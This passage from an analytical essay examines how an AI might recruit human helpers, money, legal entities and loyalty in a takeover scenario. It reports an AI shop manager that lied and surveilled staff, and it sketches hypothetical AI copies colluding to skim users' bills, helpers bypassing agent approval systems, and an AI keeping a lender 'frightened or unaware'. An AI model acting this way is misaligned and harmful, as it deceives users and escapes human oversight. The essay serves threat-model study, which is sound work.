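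It is also unclear how many of the employers were AIs. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 of the 779 tasks were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 account names. Nobody checks the labels. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of 303 listings had arrived through the channels built for software, yet the site labelled 300 of the 303 as human. People can use those channels too, so the true share of AI employers could be higher or lower than the labelled share. Artificial Studio (2026) says that none of the stories about AI hiring people were true, based on Eva Wolfangel's investigation for the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. Luna has hired two shop workers, so that is too strong as a general claim, but it is a fair warning about the site's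 publicity.

By late 2026 RentAHuman was still running and still mostly a curiosity. It had added only about 11,000 people since July. YeckehZaare found two rival sites almost empty in May, and in August one had no open jobs and the other had four. In October a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them, although the artist had placed the advertisement. RentAHuman has meanwhile moved towards customers with steadier needs. It now offers sign campaigns, user tests and data collection on its home page, and its Y Combinator profile mentions a trial of an AI-managed laundromat.

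The simplest explanation for the gap is that signing up is free, while a job exists only if somebody has an errand, money and an agent they trust with both. The site is also less necessary than its founders suggest. An agent that needs a parcel moved can book a courier company, which already has drivers, insurance and a dispatcher who deals with problems. An agent that needs staff can advertise on an ordinary job site. RentAHuman's low turnover is therefore weak evidence of how much physical work an AI could buy elsewhere. The sign-ups are better evidence that many people don't mind the idea of working for software, though signing up takes less effort than doing a job.

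### Shops, a party and a parade

Andon Labs' businesses show what happens when an agent has ordinary employees. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) describes the founders as free to sit back and observe, but they had done a great deal beforehand. According to the retail journalist Ryan, the agent, Luna, started with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card, a phone number, email and a view through the shop's security cameras. The company had also signed the lease, though Luna falsely claimed to have signed it. Luna then chose what kind of shop to open, found the stock and set the prices.

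Having people on site makes checking much easier. Luna can watch the two employees through the cameras, and each of them can see whether the other has turned up. Staff also catch the agent's mistakes. Willison quotes Andon Labs on the café in Stockholm, where fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so the agent bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf that customers can see and called it the Hall of Shame. They kept making the coffee, so they could think their manager was ridiculous and still do what it asked. But they couldn't stop its purchases, only complain about them afterwards.

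The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the San Francisco shop in a public record of AI incidents, on the grounds that the agent's lies and its camera surveillance of staff directly harmed people's rights.

Andon Labs' earlier vending machines needed more help. In Project Vend, the trial in Anthropic's own office, people did all the restocking. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support even after it had given them better tools. Staff in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* quickly manipulated the agent in charge of a similar machine there, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). An AI that depends on people for information can lose control of a plan even if no one refuses to help it.

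Language models have also brought people together without employing them. In 2025 the people running the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models share a goal and a group chat, asked the models to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. In June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco. A human volunteer hosted the event because the models could not be there. The people running the experiment had supplied the models' computers, email accounts and goal. The models got strangers to meet at a set place and time, but many of the guests probably came because AIs had organised the event, and that attraction will wear off. Semafor mentions a more practical case from early 2026, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was low and paid a person to bring more. Human organisers had already arranged the convention and everything else that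 made the delivery useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a Halloween parade that a website advertised in Dublin in 2024. People shared the listing on social media, and on 31 October a crowd lined the city centre until the police announced that there was no parade. The man who ran the site from Pakistan later said that the listing was a mistake and that people wrote the site's articles with some help from AI. So people chose the subject, published the page and spread the news, and no AI was trying to gather a crowd. The case is good evidence that a false announcement can move hundreds of people when it looks routine, but AI had a smaller part than the usual telling suggests. The crowd went home as soon as it learned the truth, which would be a problem for any plan that needed people to stay.

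### Taking orders from an app

Millions of people already take instructions from software every day. A ride-hailing app tells drivers whom to collect, which way to go and how much they will earn. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage because Uber tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to its app, as JURIST notes. A court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, but nobody in either case doubted that the drivers mostly do what the app tells them.

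Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers about doing work assigned by software for *Working with Machines* (2015). Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, knew little about it beforehand, and risked losing access to the app if they turned down too many, so most accepted nearly every ride. They responded much less to surge pricing, which raises fares in busy areas to attract more drivers, because the fares changed too fast to make driving there worthwhile.

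The drivers also found ways round the system. Some switched the app off in neighbourhoods where they didn't want passengers. One wanted a break without losing his bonus for staying available, so he parked among other drivers' cars, where he was unlikely to get a request. This is another example of the checking problem, because the company tracks the location of every car but its software couldn't detect that he was resting.

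Workers resist more effectively when they can share information. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, they can use a browser tool called Turkopticon to rate the people who hire them, so a requester who refuses to pay one worker is flagged to others. A tool like this could matter a great deal if an AI divided a harmful plan among strangers. JURIST describes a hypothetical agent that learns a person's daily routine by asking many workers for one harmless-looking observation each. None of them would know enough to object, but if they could post what they had been asked to do where other workers would see it, someone might notice that all the jobs concerned the same person.

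Gig work is strong evidence that people will follow software's instructions on routine tasks for money, without knowing much about the purpose. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same for an AI acting alone. Drivers know that a large company runs the app, that it can pay them, and that a court can fine it. They also know roughly what the next instruction will be. A driver who has accepted 500 rides might still refuse an unexplained request to leave a van outside a government building.

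### One house in Arizona

The closest precedent for one resident serving many remote workers involves no AI. Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, ran what investigators call a laptop farm. American companies mailed work computers to her home, believing that their new remote employees lived there. The employees were North Korean IT workers abroad who used other people's identities and operated the computers over the internet.

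The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023. According to the US Justice Department, it deceived 309 American companies, used the stolen identities of 68 people and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home, and she had sent another 49 devices abroad. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

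This case comes fairly close to a single human interface. The remote workers had the skills, and she supplied an address and did the physical work. But hundreds of companies interviewed the workers, sent the equipment and paid the wages, and the scheme would have earned nothing without them. An AI could need fewer people than North Korea did, since copies of it could do the remote jobs, but it would need the companies just as much.

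With the earlier 1% weekly risk of losing a helper, an arrangement like Chapman's has about a 21% chance of lasting three years, as Chapman's did. One long-lived scheme could be luck, so it doesn't show that the true weekly risk is lower. The case does show that 309 employers could each fail to notice that a laptop was in the same house as others, because none of them was in a position to see the pattern.

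Running so much of the operation through Chapman was useful, but it also meant that a search of one home exposed all of it. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Others had evidently copied the model, and investigators had learned what to look for. We can't tell from these cases how often such schemes succeed, because the Justice Department's figures leave out the ones that nobody has caught. The timing of discovery would also matter to an AI. Losing the house would be a serious setback if it wanted a steady income, but if it only wanted enough money for its next step, it might need far less than the three years that Chapman's operation lasted.

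## Accounts, contracts and property: what one person can lend an AI

The workers behind Chapman's laptops needed her American address, but as people they could own houses and sign contracts. The law treats an AI as property, like the computer it runs on, so it can't own a house or land, sign a contract, open a bank account or be sued. If a landowner tried to sell it the site for its warehouse, the AI could not take ownership and no court could order it to pay.

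An AI can, however, act in the name of someone who has these powers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 American states have adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person was aware of it. A federal law passed a year later requires the program's action to be attributable to the person it would bind. So if a dot, OpenAI's personal agent, orders a sofa on its user's instructions, the contract binds the user.

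People and companies are also legally responsible for what their software does. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. In California, a law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

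### Spending with somebody else's card

Lending an agent these powers now takes a few minutes. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a wallet for its dots. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase checks the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so the dot never receives the real one, but the charge goes to the user's card. Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*.

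Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in September. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, letting low-risk tasks through and stopping to ask the user before anything consequential. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) adds that a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, and must approve every purchase, even from a shop where they have saved a card. The user can also watch the agent's browser, take it over or stop the task.

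These approvals check less than they seem to. GeekRadar points out that the total can look right even when the shoes are the wrong size. A user who checks the size still doesn't learn why the agent wants the shoes. More importantly, the approvals protect users from their own agents, but they don't protect anyone else from an agent whose user is happy to help it, because that user will approve any purchase. A determined helper could also bypass Sentinel by running an agent on their own computer and giving it their passwords.

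Shops can refuse to deal with AI agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant within two weeks of its launch, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. But Amazon and Meta are also fighting over who controls the relationship with the customer, so a commercial deal could end a block like this. Such a block would barely slow down an AI with a willing helper, who could place the order by hand.

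Users may soon have to approve much less. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. Someone who set a limit of $100 a day could let the agent spend up to $36,500 a year by approving one rule.

The sums become much larger if we count all the users of one model. If a million people each let its copies spend $100 a month, the copies would spend $100 million a month in total. Nearly all of it would go on things the users wanted, such as groceries and train tickets. But if the copies worked together and added 1% to every bill, they could divert $1 million a month, and few users would notice that they had each lost a dollar a month. The copies would still need somewhere to send the money, normally an account that belongs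 to somebody.

### Truth Terminal's money

Cryptocurrency looks like an exception. Any person or program that has a wallet's secret key can spend what is in the wallet. The best-known AI with a cryptocurrency fortune is Truth Terminal, a language model that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, connected to an account on the social network X in 2024.

The account posted about a joke religion and wanting money. That July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October somebody else created a coin called GOAT, named after the religion. The account promoted it, and people sent some of the coins to its wallet. By mid-November the total supply of GOAT was worth more than $1 billion on paper, and the wallet's holdings were worth millions.

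Truth Terminal did not legally own anything, although news reports called it an AI millionaire. Ayrey controlled the wallet and approved the posts before they went out, so the model acted through one person, who could have ended the project at any time. He later described plans for a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to look after the assets.

Andreessen and strangers, rather than Ayrey, provided the money. They knew they were dealing with an AI, and most found that appealing. GOAT later lost more than 90% of its peak value. Truth Terminal is good evidence that an AI can attract money without deceiving anyone about what it is, but much weaker evidence that an AI could use the money alone, since any spending depended on Ayrey. If he had handed over the only copy of the key, the model could have moved the coins without him, but a warehouse bought with them would still have needed a legal owner.

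### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks that this owner could be a company with no people in it. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, starts from the American limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are known as members. An LLC generally protects its members from its debts and lets them write most of its internal rules. The method has four steps:

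1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers the program to the company, perhaps with some money.
4. The person resigns as a member.

If the company survives the fourth step, it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued with no human behind it. The AI still has no legal status, and the company owns it as property. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that this could be enough because an agreement can require a company to follow a program's output, just as it can require the company to pay rent on the first of each month.

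The fourth step is the doubtful one. The 2006 model law on which many states based their LLC rules dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because it isn't on the law's list of rules that an agreement may not change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that the statutes assume a company has members, and that courts would not read them as allowing something legislators never had in mind. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern rejects such objections, including the suggestion that judges would find a way to block these companies because they feared a robot takeover.

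Bayern's reading of the text is plausible, but Scherer's prediction about judges seems more likely to come true. A judge faced with a harmful company that nobody owned or ran would have good reason to prefer the narrower reading. An empty company would also struggle with ordinary business. An American bank has to identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening its account, and this company would have nobody to name.

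Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the danger goes well beyond one loophole, because programs can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and a company can move if one country tightens its rules. Governments, particularly in the United States, also can't tell who controls the companies they register. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, partly because the threat of prison doesn't deter a program.

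In a shorter article of the same name for the *Daily Journal* (2018), LoPucki described a consensus among legal scholars that anyone could legally put an algorithm in control of a corporation, though Scherer's objections suggest that the consensus was not complete. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. But neither rule stops a director from signing whatever documents an AI gives them.

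LoPucki's point about secrecy has held up better. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a person fronting for an AI through such a company would not have to file a report.

If one person is willing to own a company and follow an AI's instructions, the AI gains little in its daily business from removing that person. It would mainly gain the assurance that nobody could change their mind and stop following its instructions, which is also the main problem for everyone else with a company that has no people in it.

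Arbel and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called the A-corp, a company that humans own but AIs run. Courts could trace an AI's actions to the company's human owner. The company would also own the computing power and other resources its AIs needed, so the AIs would have something to lose if the company broke the law. This is a sensible way to make AIs respond to lawsuits, provided they care about keeping those resources. But it would also put money and computers under the control of AIs, and the owner might do little except sign documents.

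### What courts and legislatures have decided

No court appears to have ruled on a company with no members and an AI in charge. American courts have settled narrower questions, ruling for example that an AI can't be the inventor on a patent. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws don't clearly stop Bayern's method, because under it the legal person is the company, and the AI is the company's property.

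A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in September 2025 would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Wyoming, by contrast, has since 2021 let the members of certain companies leave part of the management to software, although such a company can be dissolved if it does nothing for a year. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU never made this idea law.

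Even a complete ban on AI personhood would allow the simplest arrangement, in which a person owns a warehouse and takes an AI's advice about it. An outsider would find it hard to tell that advice from orders.

### What the lender can take back

A person who lends an AI their name therefore removes most of the legal barriers at once, but keeps much power over the AI. They can cancel the card, change the passwords or sell the warehouse. If they sold it and kept the money, the AI couldn't sue them, and probably nobody else would have a reason to. The AI would have to keep this person content, frightened or unaware of what was going on.

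The lender also carries the risk. Owning the warehouse through an LLC would usually protect their savings from the company's debts, but it wouldn't protect them from prosecution for their own crimes, and Chapman's long sentence will have discouraged some people from copying her. The risk gives a cautious person a reason to stop early, but it may lead someone who has already broken the law for the AI to keep going, since going to the police would mean confessing.

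An AI could guard against losing a lender by finding several who could each replace the others. At the earlier 1% weekly risk of losing a helper, having three independent lenders instead of one raises the chance that at least one lasts a year from about 59% to about 93%. But the chance that at least one of them quits or tells somebody also rises, from 41% to 79%. Extra lenders therefore make sense for an ordinary business, which only has to keep trading, but they make things worse for an AI with a secret to keep, because one of them talking could be enough to expose it.

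## How willingly people help: persuasion, attachment and obedience

An AI that wants somebody to own its warehouse needs that person to think the warehouse is a reasonable idea, or at least not object to it, then sign for the land, and then stay loyal to the AI for years. Arguments about AI persuasion often fail to separate these steps, and treat a chatbot that changes people's minds about tax as evidence that an AI could raise an army. Researchers have measured changes of opinion in great detail and single acts in some detail. There seem to be no experiments on lasting loyalty to an AI, so the evidence on it comes from a few unplanned episodes.

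### Changing an opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat about a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

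The researchers tried eight strategies. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than using no strategy. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change the listener's mind, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies each time and send the one with the best score. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, so a persuasive AI doesn't have to be one of the largest.

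Knowing about the listener helped much less, adding 0.43 points on average. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had found a larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They ran 600 short debates with 900 people, who argued either with GPT-4 or with each other. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. But they ran only 150 debates of each type, so the larger study is probably the better guide. Its result weakens the old worry that an AI would persuade people by reading their hopes and fears, though neither experiment tested whether such knowledge would help it choose whom to approach.

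Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, could match an AI at persuasion. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations. After eight hours of coaching, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI, but the gap was slightly smaller.

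When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. So much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of material it can produce. On the telephone, where nobody will listen to 294 words at a time, it might do no better than a good human persuader, though it could make thousands of calls at once.

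People are harder to persuade on choices they have already thought about. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which chatbots shifted support for a candidate by only 2–3 points out of 100, though that is still more than the usual effect of political advertising. The shift occurred even though the 2,306 participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

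Labeling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to protect people from persuasion either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, with no clear difference between readers who saw an AI label and readers who saw a human one. Suspicion about an AI's motives may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot tried to correct economic misconceptions, and people who thought it was politically biased were harder to persuade. An AI that people suspected of wanting power would probably also be less persuasive.

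Most of the change also wears off.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | about 10 points | 36–42% of the effect after one month |
| Chatbots on US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | about a third after one month |
| AI on British policy issues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Humans on the same issues, 2026 | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be zero |

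These figures mostly describe the effect of a single short conversation. An AI that talked to somebody every day might keep the effect from fading by repeating itself, though it would have to keep the person interested. The effect wouldn't need to last long to influence a vote in a referendum next week, but the warehouse owner would have to stay persuaded for much longer than any of these studies lasted.

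### Getting one act

How much an AI changes people's opinions is a poor guide to whether they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs, using their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue, one of the best ways to change minds, was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

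The correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05) across 15 versions in the first experiment, but with so few versions, a true correlation of about 0.5 would also fit the data. For recruitment, it matters more that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who already agreed. An AI looking for helpers would benefit from being able to get sympathisers to act, provided that it had some.

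The effect shrank when the act was tedious. People could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, and talking to the AI added about two clicks. Even that small difference depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

AI also did well at raising money. In the 2026 tests against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for that charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers' conversations nor the AI's had a detectable effect.

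How well an AI persuades people also depends on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and compared it with written cards arguing for the same side. In conversations about investing, the AI made people more likely to stake their own bonus money. On public policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition, but not detectably more willing to donate. On health supplements, it changed some people's preferences without changing what they did. In some conversations, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics. On public policy, this raised the share of replies containing tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear from 9% to 30%, but it didn't make the AI more effective.

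All of these acts were legal, took only minutes and required little money or effort. Adding an email address to a petition about pigs commits a person to much less than signing a lease, and the researchers had already paid the participants to talk to an AI. The experiments show that a conversation with an AI can make people act, but not how quickly the effect falls as the act becomes more expensive or frightening.

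People may also do what a machine tells them without persuasion. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot led volunteers to a conference room. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it get lost on the way to the room. In smaller follow-ups, some people followed it even when it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

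The result is striking but easy to exaggerate. Even if one person in ten would have refused to follow the robot, there would be about a 6% chance that all 26 volunteers followed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers suggested the volunteers might have felt safe, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. A sign on the robot said "Emergency Guide Robot", so obeying it meant trusting whoever had put it in the building. An AI that gave orders through an official system could get the same kind of trust, which a stranger's chatbot would lack.

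Dishonest acts are a better test, since some of the helpers an AI might want would have to break rules. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn a few cents by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they set its dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. Many people who wouldn't lie themselves were willing to set a goal that required lying. This suggests that an AI could find an account holder who would tell it to make money and prefer not to ask how it did so.

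The same researchers asked people to carry out other people's instructions. When an instruction called for complete dishonesty, the human agents obeyed only about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. That is still hundreds of times the rate of one in 1,000 used earlier for a suspicious request. But nobody got into trouble for lying about a die, so the earlier figure may be far too low for petty cheating and still too high for a serious crime.

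Threats can work on people who can't be persuaded or paid to help. But a frightened person has a strong reason to tell someone, and whoever made the threat has to keep watching them. Coercion therefore suits one quick act better than a job that lasts for years.

### Keeping somebody's loyalty

GPT-4o, a flattering chatbot model, is the best example we have of people staying loyal to an AI. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, brought it back after users protested, and retired it on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship with it. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative.

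Some of these people were grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 27% of posts (402 of 1,482) expressed a relationship of this kind, while other users objected for practical reasons, complaining that they had built their work around the model and OpenAI had broken it without warning.

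*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety problem in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's withdrawal. The protests in August brought GPT-4o back. If a company found a popular model dangerous, thousands of customers might not believe the company or might not care.

But OpenAI went ahead in February, even though the campaign was at its busiest. The campaigners could post, sign petitions and cancel subscriptions, but they had no access to the computers that ran the model. Some OpenAI employees felt very differently from the campaigners. Wu quotes a member of its technical staff who had written "I hope it dies soon" about GPT-4o in November.

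The campaigners were also a small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, since 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one user in 10,000. But many attached users will never have posted on X, so the true number of attached users could be much higher.

*If Anyone Builds It* asks readers to imagine what a smart AI could achieve if it were deliberately trying to win supporters. It is fair to say that GPT-4o, which had no such plan, is closer to a minimum than a maximum. An AI that wanted supporters could remember each person's troubles and gradually ask for larger favours. However, it would have to do this without its developer noticing. GPT-4o's users were also loyal to a particular manner of speaking and called its successors "cold" and "robotic", so an AI might lose much of its following if its developer retrained it.

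### People who would take an AI's side

Some people might keep helping an AI take over even after they knew what it was doing, though most stories about AI takeover assume they would stop. Some might agree with its aims, for instance because they thought it would govern better than politicians do. Others might not care about its aims but love the AI, and help it as they would help a partner in trouble. An AI that talked to millions of people every day would be well placed to find both kinds. Those who helped out of love could be especially hard to spot, because they wouldn't share a cause or belong to a movement.

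Some people already act for what they take to be an AI's interests, which goes further than wanting a product back. In 2025, the writer Adele Lopez collected cases of people, many of them GPT-4o users, who believed they had awakened a personality in their chatbot. They published manifestos for AI rights on its behalf and shared prompts meant to recreate it in other people's chats. We can't tell from these cases how common this is, or whether the model had any interests to serve.

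Attachment can also accompany much more dangerous acts. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. Before the break-in, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him. But the plan was his own, and he had tried to get close to the royal family before he used the chatbot. The case is evidence that a chatbot can encourage someone who already wants to commit a violent crime, but not that an AI could choose a target and find a person to attack it.

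Surprisingly many people say in surveys that they would accept some form of AI rule. When IE University in Madrid asked in 2021 about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, 51% of Europeans were in favour, although 69% in Britain were against. Some of that support probably reflects dissatisfaction with politicians. An algorithm that is given seats by law, and that voters could remove, is also quite different from an AI that takes power against people's wishes.

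Surveys are even less useful for estimating how many people would support a takeover. In a 2013 American poll, 4% of voters said shape-shifting lizard people controlled the world. Some were presumably joking or not paying attention. If a survey found that 4% of people would help an AI overthrow the government, we couldn't tell whether the real figure was 4%, 0.1% or zero. How easily an AI could recruit helpers depends heavily on which is right.

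### Willing people and useful people

Small average effects can matter a great deal when an AI needs only a few helpers. Suppose that willingness to help with something suspicious follows a bell curve, and that only the most willing person in every 1,000 would say yes. If a conversation made everyone more willing by 12.9 points, the shift seen for political opinions, on a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 3.9 people in 1,000 would say yes. If one person in 100 reported the approach in either case, the AI's chance of finding a helper before being reported would rise from 9% to about 28%.

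Most of the extra recruits would later change their minds, though. Once the effect had faded to 1.9 points, only about 1.2 people in 1,000 would still be willing. Nobody knows whether willingness to help an AI changes over time the way an opinion about tax does, and a person who has already signed something might find it hard to back out. But the calculation explains why the same evidence can seem alarming for a plan that takes an afternoon and much less so for one that takes years.

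The calculation also assumes that any helper will do. That is roughly true for renting a van but false for much of what a takeover would require. Suppose only 20 people in the world could approve a certain change at a power company or a laboratory. If one person in 1,000 is willing, the chance that at least one of the 20 would help is about 2%, compared with 99.3% for 5,000 strangers. Persuasion that raised the share to 3.9 in 1,000 would increase that 2% chance to about 7.5%. If the change needed two particular people to agree, and their decisions were independent, the chance at the original rate would be one in a million.

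People in such posts may also be harder to recruit than average, because employers vet some of them and they have careers to lose. Knowledge by itself seems to offer only modest protection against persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more, though nobody was asked to betray an employer.

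An AI could get around a reluctant expert by finding a less careful laboratory, or by supplying the knowledge itself and directing somebody willing but untrained. It could also hide its aim inside a routine request, since an engineer who already uses an AI at work might approve a change without feeling recruited. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI still has to reach the people it is trying to persuade, and that platforms are likely to check identities more strictly. That would be a serious obstacle for an outsider writing to a power station's engineers, but those engineers may already spend eight hours a day working with an AI assistant provided by their company.

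## How many people it takes to hold power

An AI that wanted to rule a town, rather than just keep a warehouse there, would need many people to go on obeying it. Human rulers have the same problem, and several well-known political writers concluded that even a tyrant depends on many people who could refuse to help. People who disagree about AI takeover often disagree about whether machines would change this dependence.

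### Why rulers need other people

Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* as a student in about 1552. He argued that a tyrant is kept in power by five or six people who have his ear and share the plunder, not by his guards. Under those six, 600 people profit, and the 600 give 6,000 others jobs running provinces or finances. Millions more have something to gain from these people. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a ruler's helpers are hard to count. The tyrant deals with six people, but the first three levels below him contain 6,606, or about one person in 2,400 in a country of 16 million.

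The people nearest the ruler are also the most dangerous to him. La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume argued more generally that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only "opinion" to support them. By this he mostly meant people's belief that the government benefits them or has a right to rule. A sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion. Fear alone isn't enough, because one man can overpower only a few people, and others fear him only if they expect someone to carry out his threats. This applies even more strongly to an AI with no body, as long as it needs people to carry out its threats.

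Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a theory of resistance. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw. Sharp thinks withdrawing it has more effect when more people refuse, more institutions join them, and the ruler depends on them more.

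Even a ruler who is willing to kill people needs the consent of the police, soldiers and executioners who would do the killing, and of the people who feed, clothe and arm them. The social scientist Brian Martin makes this point in *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (2010), an entry in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace. Summy (1994), in *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent*, questions whether ruthlessness is the right thing to look at, and dependence seems more important. A ruler whose income comes from a copper mine has to worry about the miners, but he can ignore pensioners unless they win over somebody he needs.

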